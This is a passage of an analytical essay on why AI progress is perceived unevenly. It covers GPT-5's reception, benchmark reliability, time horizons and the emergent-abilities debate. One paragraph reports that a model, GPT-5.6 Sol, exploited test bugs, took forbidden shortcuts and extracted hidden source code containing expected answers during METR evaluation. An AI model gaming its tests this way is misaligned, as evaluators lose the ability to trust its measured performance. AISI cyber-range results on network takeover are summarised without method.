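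Most people don't do graduate-level science, so they had no occasion to notice AI getting better at it. They saw chatbots that invented facts and couldn't count the letters in "strawberry". Lovely found that many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the weeks after its announcement. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal, WIRED and the New York Times ran headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down. Lovely worried that policymakers would stop paying attention to progress they couldn't see for themselves.

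In June 2024, Lovely wrote that there had been only marginal improvements since GPT-4 and predicted that the next generation of models would disappoint. He later withdrew the first claim in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, a companion piece in his newsletter, Obsolete. He also wrote there that the AI specialists he followed online were "freaking out" about o3 while most of the press ignored it.

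That contrast helps to separate his explanation from habituation. Specialists see every release, so they should have been the least excited if repeated exposure dulls people's reactions. Apparently they were the most excited, which is what we would expect if people miss gains they can't judge. Even François Chollet, a co-creator of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark whom some regard as a sceptic about scaling, called o3 a "genuine breakthrough". With GPT-2, laypeople were amazed and academics were unimpressed. Anyone could judge its story about unicorns without the physics training needed to judge an answer about quantum mechanics.

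The evidence about the press is weaker, because Lovely gives no systematic count of articles. There are also more ordinary reasons for the silence. OpenAI announced o3 five days before Christmas, and the scores came from OpenAI itself. Epoch AI lists the model's release date as 16 April 2025, so most reporters could not have tried it when it was announced. A journalist who waited for the release was being cautious, whether or not they understood the benchmarks.

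### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. The launch-day article *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) described a shift "from giant leaps to incremental gains" across the industry. New Scientist reported that the model's modest gains suggested progress was slowing. The New Yorker asked "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

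Lovely replied in Obsolete that people were comparing GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, but remembered GPT-4 as an advance on much older technology. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scores 150.0, only 2 points above the previous record holder, OpenAI's o3-pro (148.0), but 24 points above the original GPT-4 (125.8). The table lists the models that held the record between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

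| Model | Release | Score | Gain on previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.9 | 2.2 |
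| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.2 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 148.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.0 |

Frequent releases split a 24-point gain into ten steps, eight of them no bigger than 2.2 points. If OpenAI and its rivals had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the whole gain would have appeared on one day.

Whether a small step means slow progress also depends on how long the step took. GPT-5 came 58 days after o3-pro and scored 2 points higher, a rate of about 12 points a year. According to Epoch AI, the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. These similar rates give no reason to think progress was stopping, though the comparison is rough because the uncertainty ranges for GPT-5 and o3-pro overlap and the scores shift a little whenever Epoch AI refits the index.

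But splitting can't be the whole explanation. The two largest steps in the table came in the second half of 2024, when o1-mini and o1 raised the record by almost 13 points. In November, between those two releases, many writers published articles declaring that AI had hit a wall. Both o1 models reason for longer before they answer, which helps most with mathematics, programming and science. Lovely's explanation seems to fit that episode better than one based on the size of the steps.

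It is harder to compare GPT-5's advance over GPT-4 with GPT-4's advance over GPT-3, because the index has no score for GPT-3. Epoch AI compared them using METR's time horizons, and found that the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By this measure the second advance was somewhat smaller, although it took five months less.

Recent progress looks much smaller on older benchmarks. Alex Wilkins, who wrote the New Scientist article, pointed Lovely to MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 scored only a few points higher. But GPT-5 could have gained at most 14 points over GPT-4, because scores can't exceed 100%. Researchers call such a test saturated, meaning that scores are already too close to the maximum to show large improvements.

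There were other good reasons to be disappointed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had set expectations very high by comparing the model to a PhD-level expert on any topic. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that at launch OpenAI made GPT-5 the only choice in ChatGPT without warning, and that the router, which chooses the version of the model that answers, failed immediately. OpenAI had to give paying users their older models back. GPT-5 also did not clearly beat its competitors. The forecaster Peter Wildeford noted in *GPT-5* that it did not outperform xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI tests, and that its advance in difficult mathematics was in line with the trend.

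People who had followed every release were right that they learned little from GPT-5. By June, when o3-pro came out, they already expected most of what GPT-5 could do. But it was a mistake to conclude from one small step that AI had stopped improving.

### Whether later gains matter to ordinary users

All five explanations assume that the observer is missing something, which may not be true of an office worker who uses a chatbot to draft emails. GPT-4 already wrote good emails, and a model that is better at quantum mechanics doesn't write noticeably better ones. The later gain is close to zero for this person, so it would be unfair to call their reaction habituation.

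Lovely concedes part of this in Obsolete. The original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, and the versions that could follow them opened the technology to millions of people. He thinks that as models improve, less uncharted territory remains, and that what is left is "almost by definition, less transformative". He also acknowledges that benchmarks may exaggerate practical value. In one METR experiment, AI tools appeared to slow programmers down even though the programmers thought the tools were helping, which suggests that observers can also see gains that aren't there.

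The best reply is that the office worker is right about emails but has learned little about AI. Someone who wants to know whether AI could speed up drug discovery or help an attacker break into a bank has to look at those tasks, where GPT-4 was far from adequate. Some customers seemed to notice a difference. Altman told journalists that business demand for OpenAI's models doubled after GPT-5 was released, although he had an interest in saying so.

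Even ordinary users judge whether a model is adequate by what they have tried. A person who asked GPT-4 to sort out a year of accounts and got nonsense probably stopped giving it that kind of job. They now ask only for things the old model could do, so a much better model looks the same to them. They would have to try the accounts again to find out whether anything had changed.

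## The view that first demonstrations promise too much

A person who gave up on GPT-4 after it botched their accounts may have expected too much of it. A demonstration shows that a machine can do something, and viewers easily assume that it will do it whenever they ask. In that case the initial shock was mistaken and led to the later calm.

Suppose a system succeeds on 20% of attempts, but someone who has only seen an impressive demonstration believes it succeeds on 90%. Two years later, a new version does succeed on 90%. That viewer sees nothing new, because they already believed the system was this reliable, while someone who used the first version and saw how often it failed should notice a large difference. So if this explanation is right, later gains should feel most expected to people who have seen many demonstrations and used the systems little.

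The eighteenth-century writer Samuel Johnson told James Boswell that a woman preaching was like a dog walking on its hind legs. The dog doesn't do it well, but people are "surprised to find it done at all". In O'Reilly's *The AI Blues*, written almost two years after ChatGPT's release, a technology writer applies the remark to ChatGPT. He recalls that everyone was amazed by it despite its mistakes, but became less forgiving once they used it for real work. When he first asked it how to improve a working program, its advice to use more functions and clearer variable names seemed sensible, but by the second or third time he had noticed that the advice was always much the same.

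He had found out that the answers were generic, which he couldn't have learned from the first one. This differs from habituation, in which he would have grown bored with good answers.

### Choosing what to show

Developers usually choose which results to publish. If a system produces a good result on 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one good result in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-2's story about unicorns was the best of ten attempts.

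| True success rate | Chance that a single attempt is good | Chance that the best of ten is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% |

The last column shows that a good best-of-ten result is about 90 times as likely from the 20% system as from the 0.1% system, so it is strong evidence that the ability is more than a fluke. But it is only 1.12 times as likely from the 90% system as from the 20% system, so it hardly helps a viewer tell a dependable system from an undependable one.

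A viewer who mistakes the best of ten attempts for a typical one will use the middle column, where a good result is 4.5 times as likely from the 90% system as from the 20% system. If they start with even odds between the two, they will end up 82% sure that they are looking at the 90% system, when they should be only 53% sure.

Real attempts at the same task are often not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A system might likewise have a 20% success rate because it always solves one task in five and never solves the others. Repeating a task would then give the same result each time, but a developer who tried ten different tasks would again have an 89% chance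 of finding at least one to show. A customer with some other task might fail however often they tried.

Developers can also choose the conditions of a test. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a headline score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that this score relied on a specialised harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness. Both results are genuine, but people can't tell from the headline score how the model will do without the specialised harness.

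### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a ride he took in a Waymo car in about 2014. The car drove him around Palo Alto perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close.

He now says that demos leave him "extremely unimpressed". In his terms, a system that works 90% of the time has only its first nine. It needs a second nine to reach 99% and a third to reach 99.9%, and he thinks each takes about the same amount of work. He guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines during his five years there.

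A system with n nines of reliability has a failure rate of 10⁻ⁿ. Each new nine removes nine tenths of the remaining failures, but the success rate rises by 9 percentage points, then 0.9, then 0.09. Anyone watching the success rate will think that progress is slowing, even if the engineers are achieving as much as before. If each nine takes the same amount of work, and a product needs five nines but the demonstration had one, four fifths of the work remains.

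One perfect ride can't show how reliable a self-driving car is. A car that fails on one ride in ten will give a perfect ride 90% of the time. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that a car fails on fewer than one ride in 100,000 would take about 300,000 perfect rides.

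Karpathy gave no measurements to support the claim that each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, but the history of driverless cars is broadly consistent with slow progress after a good demonstration. He traces the first demonstrations to the 1980s, including a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. Waymo has offered fully autonomous rides in San Francisco since 2022, about eight years after Karpathy's own ride. It now operates in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), though its cars still can't take passengers to or from Los Angeles International Airport. Waymo reports that its crashes per million miles have fallen every year since 2023.

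Karpathy told Patel that driverless cars were "nowhere near done" and that few were on the road. The second point is less true now. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch, reports that paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026. But Karpathy would call the job finished only when people no longer need a driving licence, which is still a long way off.

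Patel doubted that language models would take as long as self-driving cars. He argued that much of the work on cars went into basic perception and common sense, that today's models already have some of both, and that copying a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed that software spreads much faster than anything physical, but thought the models still had many gaps. He also pointed out that a mistake in production software can expose the personal data of millions of people, so some programming needs as many nines of reliability as driving does.

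Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, doubts that more work of the same kind will be enough. In *Rebooting AI* (2019), he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis describe three gaps between what people believe about AI and what it can do. The "gullibility gap" is the tendency to credit a machine with human understanding because it behaves a little like a person. The "illusory progress gap" is the mistake of treating success on easy problems as progress on hard ones. The "robustness gap" is the difference between a method that works some of the time and one that works all of the time. Marcus and Davis think developers wrongly assume that a little more effort and data will close this last gap. They argue that machines also need common sense and an understanding of cause and effect.

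Karpathy thinks that after a good demonstration a dependable product will probably arrive, but late, while Marcus thinks the demonstrated method may never produce one.

### How far "sometimes" is from "usually"

METR's time horizons give a measure of this gap. On the original version of its task suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, the longest METR had recorded. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The 50% horizon was almost eleven times as long as the 80% horizon, and many users would still find 80% success too low.

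METR gets both figures from a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. It can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two published horizons imply that k is about 0.585. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds. Nobody should take that number literally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the calculation shows how steeply a horizon can shrink as the required success rate rises.

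The elevenfold gap is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 did unusually well on the longer tasks, which flattens the curve and widens the gap between the two horizons. METR (2026) later corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Some of the successes counted in such figures may also be ones a user would reject. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured horizon depended heavily on how the researchers scored attempts in which the model exploited bugs in the test or took forbidden shortcuts. They detected more such attempts than with any other public model they had tested in the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

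The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on a simulated company network it built, called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control of the network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

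AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (a later version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that the checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to establish that reliability doubled. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded overall, the newer one would do at least this much better by luck nearly one time in five. But the first completion of Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

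On a 32-step task, even a real doubling of the completion rate could come from a small improvement at each step. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a 30% chance of finishing all 32 would require about 96.3% success per step, and a 60% chance would require about 98.4%.

AISI's networks were also easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the models weren't penalized for setting off security alerts. A success rate of 6 in 10 therefore doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company, and AISI doesn't claim that it does.

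### Impressive models and useful models

Even a dependable ability may be less useful than it looks. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, writes that models are getting "more impressive" at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but "more useful" only at the rate predicted by people who expect it much later. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It had not done so, and he concluded that he had been wrong about what such work requires and that critics of AI are sometimes right to change their standards.

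Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. He recounts a dinner at which a biologist described checking slides to see whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job includes many such small tasks. A human worker learns them without anyone building a training system for each one.

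His own experience had led him toward the same view. In an earlier essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models to tidy transcripts and find clips worth sharing. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these jobs and found them impressive but hard to get useful labour from.

Slow adoption could also explain why impressive models change so little at first, since companies take time to reorganise. Patel rejects this explanation, arguing that skilled immigrants start work quickly, so a model as capable as a person would too. His argument is good for a model that could do a whole job, but less convincing for one that can do a third of a job, because the employer would have to redesign the job before getting much benefit.

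Figures from inside AI companies give Patel some support. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete in real work are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. He reports that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short time to infer a trend from, but METR's own findings agree with Naam's explanation that benchmarks favour tidy tasks a computer can mark. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when the researchers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

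### When reliability came quickly

Karpathy gave one of the best counterexamples to a long march of nines. In October 2025, he told Patel that coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, still felt to him like elementary-school students. In February 2026, Simon Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The Decoder reported that Karpathy thought Claude and OpenAI's Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence".

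This was one expert's impression, and "basically work" may mean 90% or 99% reliability rather than 99.999%. But programmers can run the code and throw it away if it fails, so they may not need 99.999%.

*The AI Blues* is about disappointment, but it contains two smaller examples. Its writer had long asked language models for a Petrarchan sonnet and for a program that tests whether a number is prime. Early models got the rhyme scheme wrong and wrote code that classified 21 as prime. By the time he wrote the essay, the leading models could do both tasks, though he still complained that their answers were dull.

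The improvement in computer security was faster still. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. It also solved the six longest tasks in AISI's narrower set on every attempt, although each would take a human expert at least eight hours. Within a month of the first Mythos result, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI later reported 3 of 10.

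METR finds similar trends in its 50% and 80% horizons, so we can estimate how long the gap between them lasts. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizon has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. An elevenfold gap is about 3.4 doublings, so at that pace, models would take a little over 14 months to become 80% reliable on tasks they now complete half the time. But the two horizons don't always rise together. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% success without improving on the best older model at 80%.

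Some evidence also suggests that usefulness has grown faster than Patel's contrast implies. AI revenue in 2025 was nearly twice the median forecast in a survey, which Epoch AI presents as a possible counterexample. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi describes METR's investigation of how much AI was helping Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. The uncertainty range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic withheld some of the key findings from the published version. Patel had already made an exception for coding, which is a large part of AI research, so the result doesn't show that models are equally useful elsewhere.

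### When a large first reaction is justified

Whether someone has overreacted to a demonstration depends on which belief they changed. After his Waymo ride, Karpathy had good reason to be almost certain that a computer could drive through Palo Alto. But he was wrong to conclude that a dependable service was close, because he could learn almost nothing from one ride about the failure rate or how fast it was falling. Someone who sees a coding agent succeed once is in a similar position. They could defend a confident forecast of reliability much more easily if they also had several months of results on the same tasks.

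The harm done by a failure matters too. If a system succeeds 20% of the time and attempts are independent, it needs five attempts on average to produce a good result. A programmer with thorough tests, or a film-maker who can recognise a good clip, can discard the failed ones. For them, the first demonstration may justify a big change of plan even though the system usually fails. A passenger can't undo a crash, so they should wait for evidence from many thousands of rides.

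For the same reason, a bank's head of security had good reason to react strongly to the first result on AISI's network, 3 successes in 10 attempts. If an attacker could make five independent attempts without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one success would be about 83%. Real defenders might notice the first failure, which makes the danger lower and harder to estimate, but they couldn't dismiss the result just because the model failed seven times out of ten. A manager who took the same result as proof that AI could run the bank's network unattended would have overreacted, because that job requires success nearly every time.

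## Whether the jump lies in the system or in the audience

The first demonstration of an ability can shock people for two reasons. The ability may have appeared suddenly between one model and the next, so that even a careful observer couldn't have seen it coming, or it may have grown steadily for years while most people weren't watching. People should expect more shocks if the ability appeared suddenly, but if it grew steadily, they mostly need better measurements.

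### Predictable loss and unpredictable skills

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that loss falls regularly enough as language models grow for developers to plan a budget around it, but that nobody could predict which skills a larger model would have. They compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a given day. Any single task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes slowly.

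They gave three examples. In the GPT-3 family, every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the model with 13 billion got 8% and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, every version of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, but the version with 280 billion scored 60%. A family of Google models that write programs hardly improved over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when their size next doubled.

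Ganguli and colleagues also described a kind of surprise unrelated to size. People can type anything into a language model, so an ability may go unnoticed until somebody asks for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that the right inputs could make it discuss any topic. In such cases the system had the ability before anyone tried it.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. The paper lists dozens of examples, including WiC, the word-meaning test on which nostalgebraist thought GPT-3 had levelled off. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it saw a single worked example, and its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault. Google's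 PaLM later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested.

### How steady gains can look like an arrival

The earlier arithmetic for a ten-step job also explains how steady gains can look sudden. If errors are again independent, a model that gets each step of a 20-step task right with probability p completes the whole task with probability p²⁰.

| Success per step | Average number of correct steps | Whole task succeeds |
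|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 of 20 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 of 20 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 of 20 | 36% |
| 98% | 19.6 of 20 | 67% |

Engineers who count correct steps will see a modest improvement from 16 to 19.6, while a customer who counts finished tasks will see a model that almost never works become one that usually does. The error rate in each row is at most half that in the row above, so steadily reducing errors is enough to make an ability seem to appear suddenly.

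A small test makes the change look even more abrupt. At 70% per step, the model gets 14 steps right on average but finishes only about 0.08% of tasks. It would score zero on a 100-task test about 92% of the time, and a reader would naturally conclude that it couldn't do the task at all.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used the same reasoning to challenge the idea of emergence. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, the chance of getting one token right is

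p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α),

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that p rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. When the scoring requires all L tokens of an answer to be right, accuracy is roughly p(N)^L. This stays near zero for small models and then climbs steeply. If the scoring counts wrong tokens instead, the expected number is roughly L × (1 − p(N)), which falls gradually. The formula assumes that errors are independent, and the three authors acknowledge that they aren't.

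"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the jump comes from how answers are scored, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on the GPT-3 family. The models' accuracy seemed to jump on long answers, but scoring the same answers by their distance from the correct one showed smooth improvement with size. With many more test questions, even the smallest models got some problems exactly right, more often than chance would explain. OpenAI also offered only four sizes at the time, and the gap between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters makes a steep improvement look like a sudden one.

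"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. Both rules give no credit for a near miss. The paper also shows that ordinary image models can be made to appear to gain sudden abilities by scoring them more harshly.

So the jump may be in the scoring, rather than in either the system or the audience. It still matters in practice, because a person who needs the correct sum can't use an answer with four digits out of five right, and for them the ability does arrive suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues do weaken the claim that nobody could have seen it coming. But it was reasonable for people in 2020 who had only the published accuracy scores to be surprised, because they lacked the finer measurements.

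### Jumps that remain under finer measurement

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They checked six BIG-Bench tasks and found that loss was already improving in small models whose scores had not moved. They still considered all-or-nothing scoring an incomplete explanation, because some jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer to get partly right. They also could not predict from the loss at what model size a jump would come.

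Schaeffer and his co-authors replied that multiple-choice scoring is harsh too, since a model gets full marks or none depending on which option it rates highest. They rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared. A year later, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues including Koyejo, complicated this picture. It followed individual test questions from loss to final score in five families of models.

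On the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a science test, the probability that a model gave the correct answer, out of everything it might have written, had a correlation above 0.75 with the computing power used to train it for about 90% of questions. When the researchers compared the correct answer only with the other options, this held for just 40% of questions. A larger model may become more confident in the right answer and even more confident in a particular wrong one, so predicting the score requires predicting both. The Brier score didn't solve this problem, so a measure can remove the sudden jumps and still be hard to forecast.

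Some jumps may also be real events in training. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many small models on addition, changing only the random starting conditions, and tested them on longer numbers than those used in training. At many sizes, most models did either well or badly, with few in between. Training only one model at each size can therefore show a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on luck. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes the change as gradual across a population of models even when individual models jump.

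A company that trains one enormous model gets only one draw from such a population. If 30% of models of that size would acquire the skill and this one does, the result has 1.7 bits of surprisal even for an observer who knew the exact odds. But the experiment used small models and simple addition, so it doesn't establish how much luck matters in the largest models.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) goes further and claims a real internal reorganisation, because several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time. This evidence also comes from small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

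### Predicting scores from smaller models

If skills are unpredictable, attempts to predict test scores from smaller models should keep failing, and in 2025 they often did. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no clear pattern. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which training data looked better. Lourie, Hu and Cho thought better methods might overcome these difficulties.

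All three soon helped to develop such a method. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to use the first fifth of a model's training to predict its scores for the rest. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve. The network also gave ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time. They contained it 77.6% of the time, so they were well calibrated. The models it was tested on had at most 12 billion parameters, and predicting the end of a training run from its beginning is easier than predicting the scores of a model whose training hasn't started.

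*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of finished models to estimate the best score that developers could realistically reach with a given amount of computing power. It fits a curve to the models from one period and checks it against those from the next. On four of six tests, the curve stayed accurate to within about two percentage points. On hard mathematics, newer models kept beating it because developers were finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Most periods were three months long, so these results show only that the curves were stable in the short term.

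None of this helps much when all the small models score zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by giving the models part of the answer. A model that can't solve a problem alone may solve it after reading the first half of a worked solution. Accuracy rises smoothly as the hints get longer, and a longer hint has much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers fit one curve to both hint length and model size, then extend it to predict the accuracy of a large model with no hints.

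They tried this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used only models trained with at most 10²⁰ computing operations to predict the score of a model trained with a thousand times as many. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while the standard method's was 13 points too low. Across all the tests and model families they reported, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

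This test was retrospective, since the large models already existed. But it suggests that some abilities that appear suddenly in the published scores can be detected earlier with a different measure. A developer who could have run such a test and didn't has less excuse for being surprised than a reader of GPT-3's accuracy tables had in 2020. The method requires worked solutions to a known set of problems, so developers can't use it to predict abilities that nobody has thought to test, such as those players found in AI Dungeon.

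### How often technologies jump

A longer historical record might show whether sudden progress is common. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, examined 38 trends in the history of technology in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Korzekwa (2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. From 1826 to 1929 the record span grew by about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken over a century at that pace.

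Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump worth ten years or more, and 15 had one worth at least a hundred. These shares are much too high to use as a base rate, because the project began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, many of them from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). The researchers were also unsure about most of the jumps they found. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* lists only ten events that clearly broke a trend by more than a century, and five that clearly did so by ten to a hundred years.

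The size of a jump depends heavily on how slow the old trend was. AI Impacts estimates that the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, equalled 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate in the speed of sending a short message. Until then, messages had crossed the ocean by ship, and ships had been getting faster very gradually.

A jump in a trend also doesn't have to surprise anyone. The George Washington Bridge was more than a century ahead of the trend in bridge span length, but New Yorkers had watched it being built for about four years.

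The same measure can be applied to AI using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The largest single step between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was the 6.6 points that o1-mini added in September 2024. The record had risen by 4.2 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the step equaled about two years of progress at that rate. That is a lot for one release, but well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires. The index averages over many tests, however, and as Ganguli and colleagues pointed out, an average can change steadily while particular skills change abruptly.

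### ChatGPT and the public

ChatGPT is a clear case of a jump in the audience. When OpenAI released it in November 2022, specialists had been using GPT-3 for more than two years, and Gwern describes ChatGPT as little more than an improved InstructGPT with a better interface. It was a fairly small later gain for specialists, but for most of the public it was the first demonstration that a computer could hold a useful conversation.

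In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written six months before the launch, Gwern described a growing gap between the two groups. He thought that in 2000 the AI that people could run at home was little different from the best in the world, because all of it was bad. By 2022, Google's PaLM was vastly better than the chatbot in an Alexa speaker, but people still judged the field by poor translations from free websites and YouTube's automatic captions. Someone who went from Alexa to ChatGPT in one evening therefore saw several years of progress at once.

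He thought the same had happened with pictures. To most people, AI art had gone "overnight" from funny blobs of texture to something that could replace a freelance illustrator.

Gwern later called the launch of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. He thinks such moments are impossible to predict, partly because "ordinary people don't know what it will take to convince them". The same reaction, he thinks, might not have come until GPT-4, or until a model had the personality of Claude 3. If he is right, the date of the shock depended largely on luck and on how the models were presented, and even someone who knew exactly what they could do could not have forecast it.

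People whose idea of AI was years out of date had a lot to learn from ChatGPT, so their surprise wasn't necessarily an overreaction. They would have been wrong only if they concluded that the technology itself had leapt forward in November 2022. They might then have expected another leap of the same size within months, and could easily have decided that progress had stalled when the next models were merely better.

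The case also complicates the idea that only the first demonstration of an ability shocks people. OpenAI had already shown the underlying ability in 2020, but a smaller improvement later caused more commotion. A better rule might be that people react to the first demonstration they encounter.

### Later gains that were larger than the first

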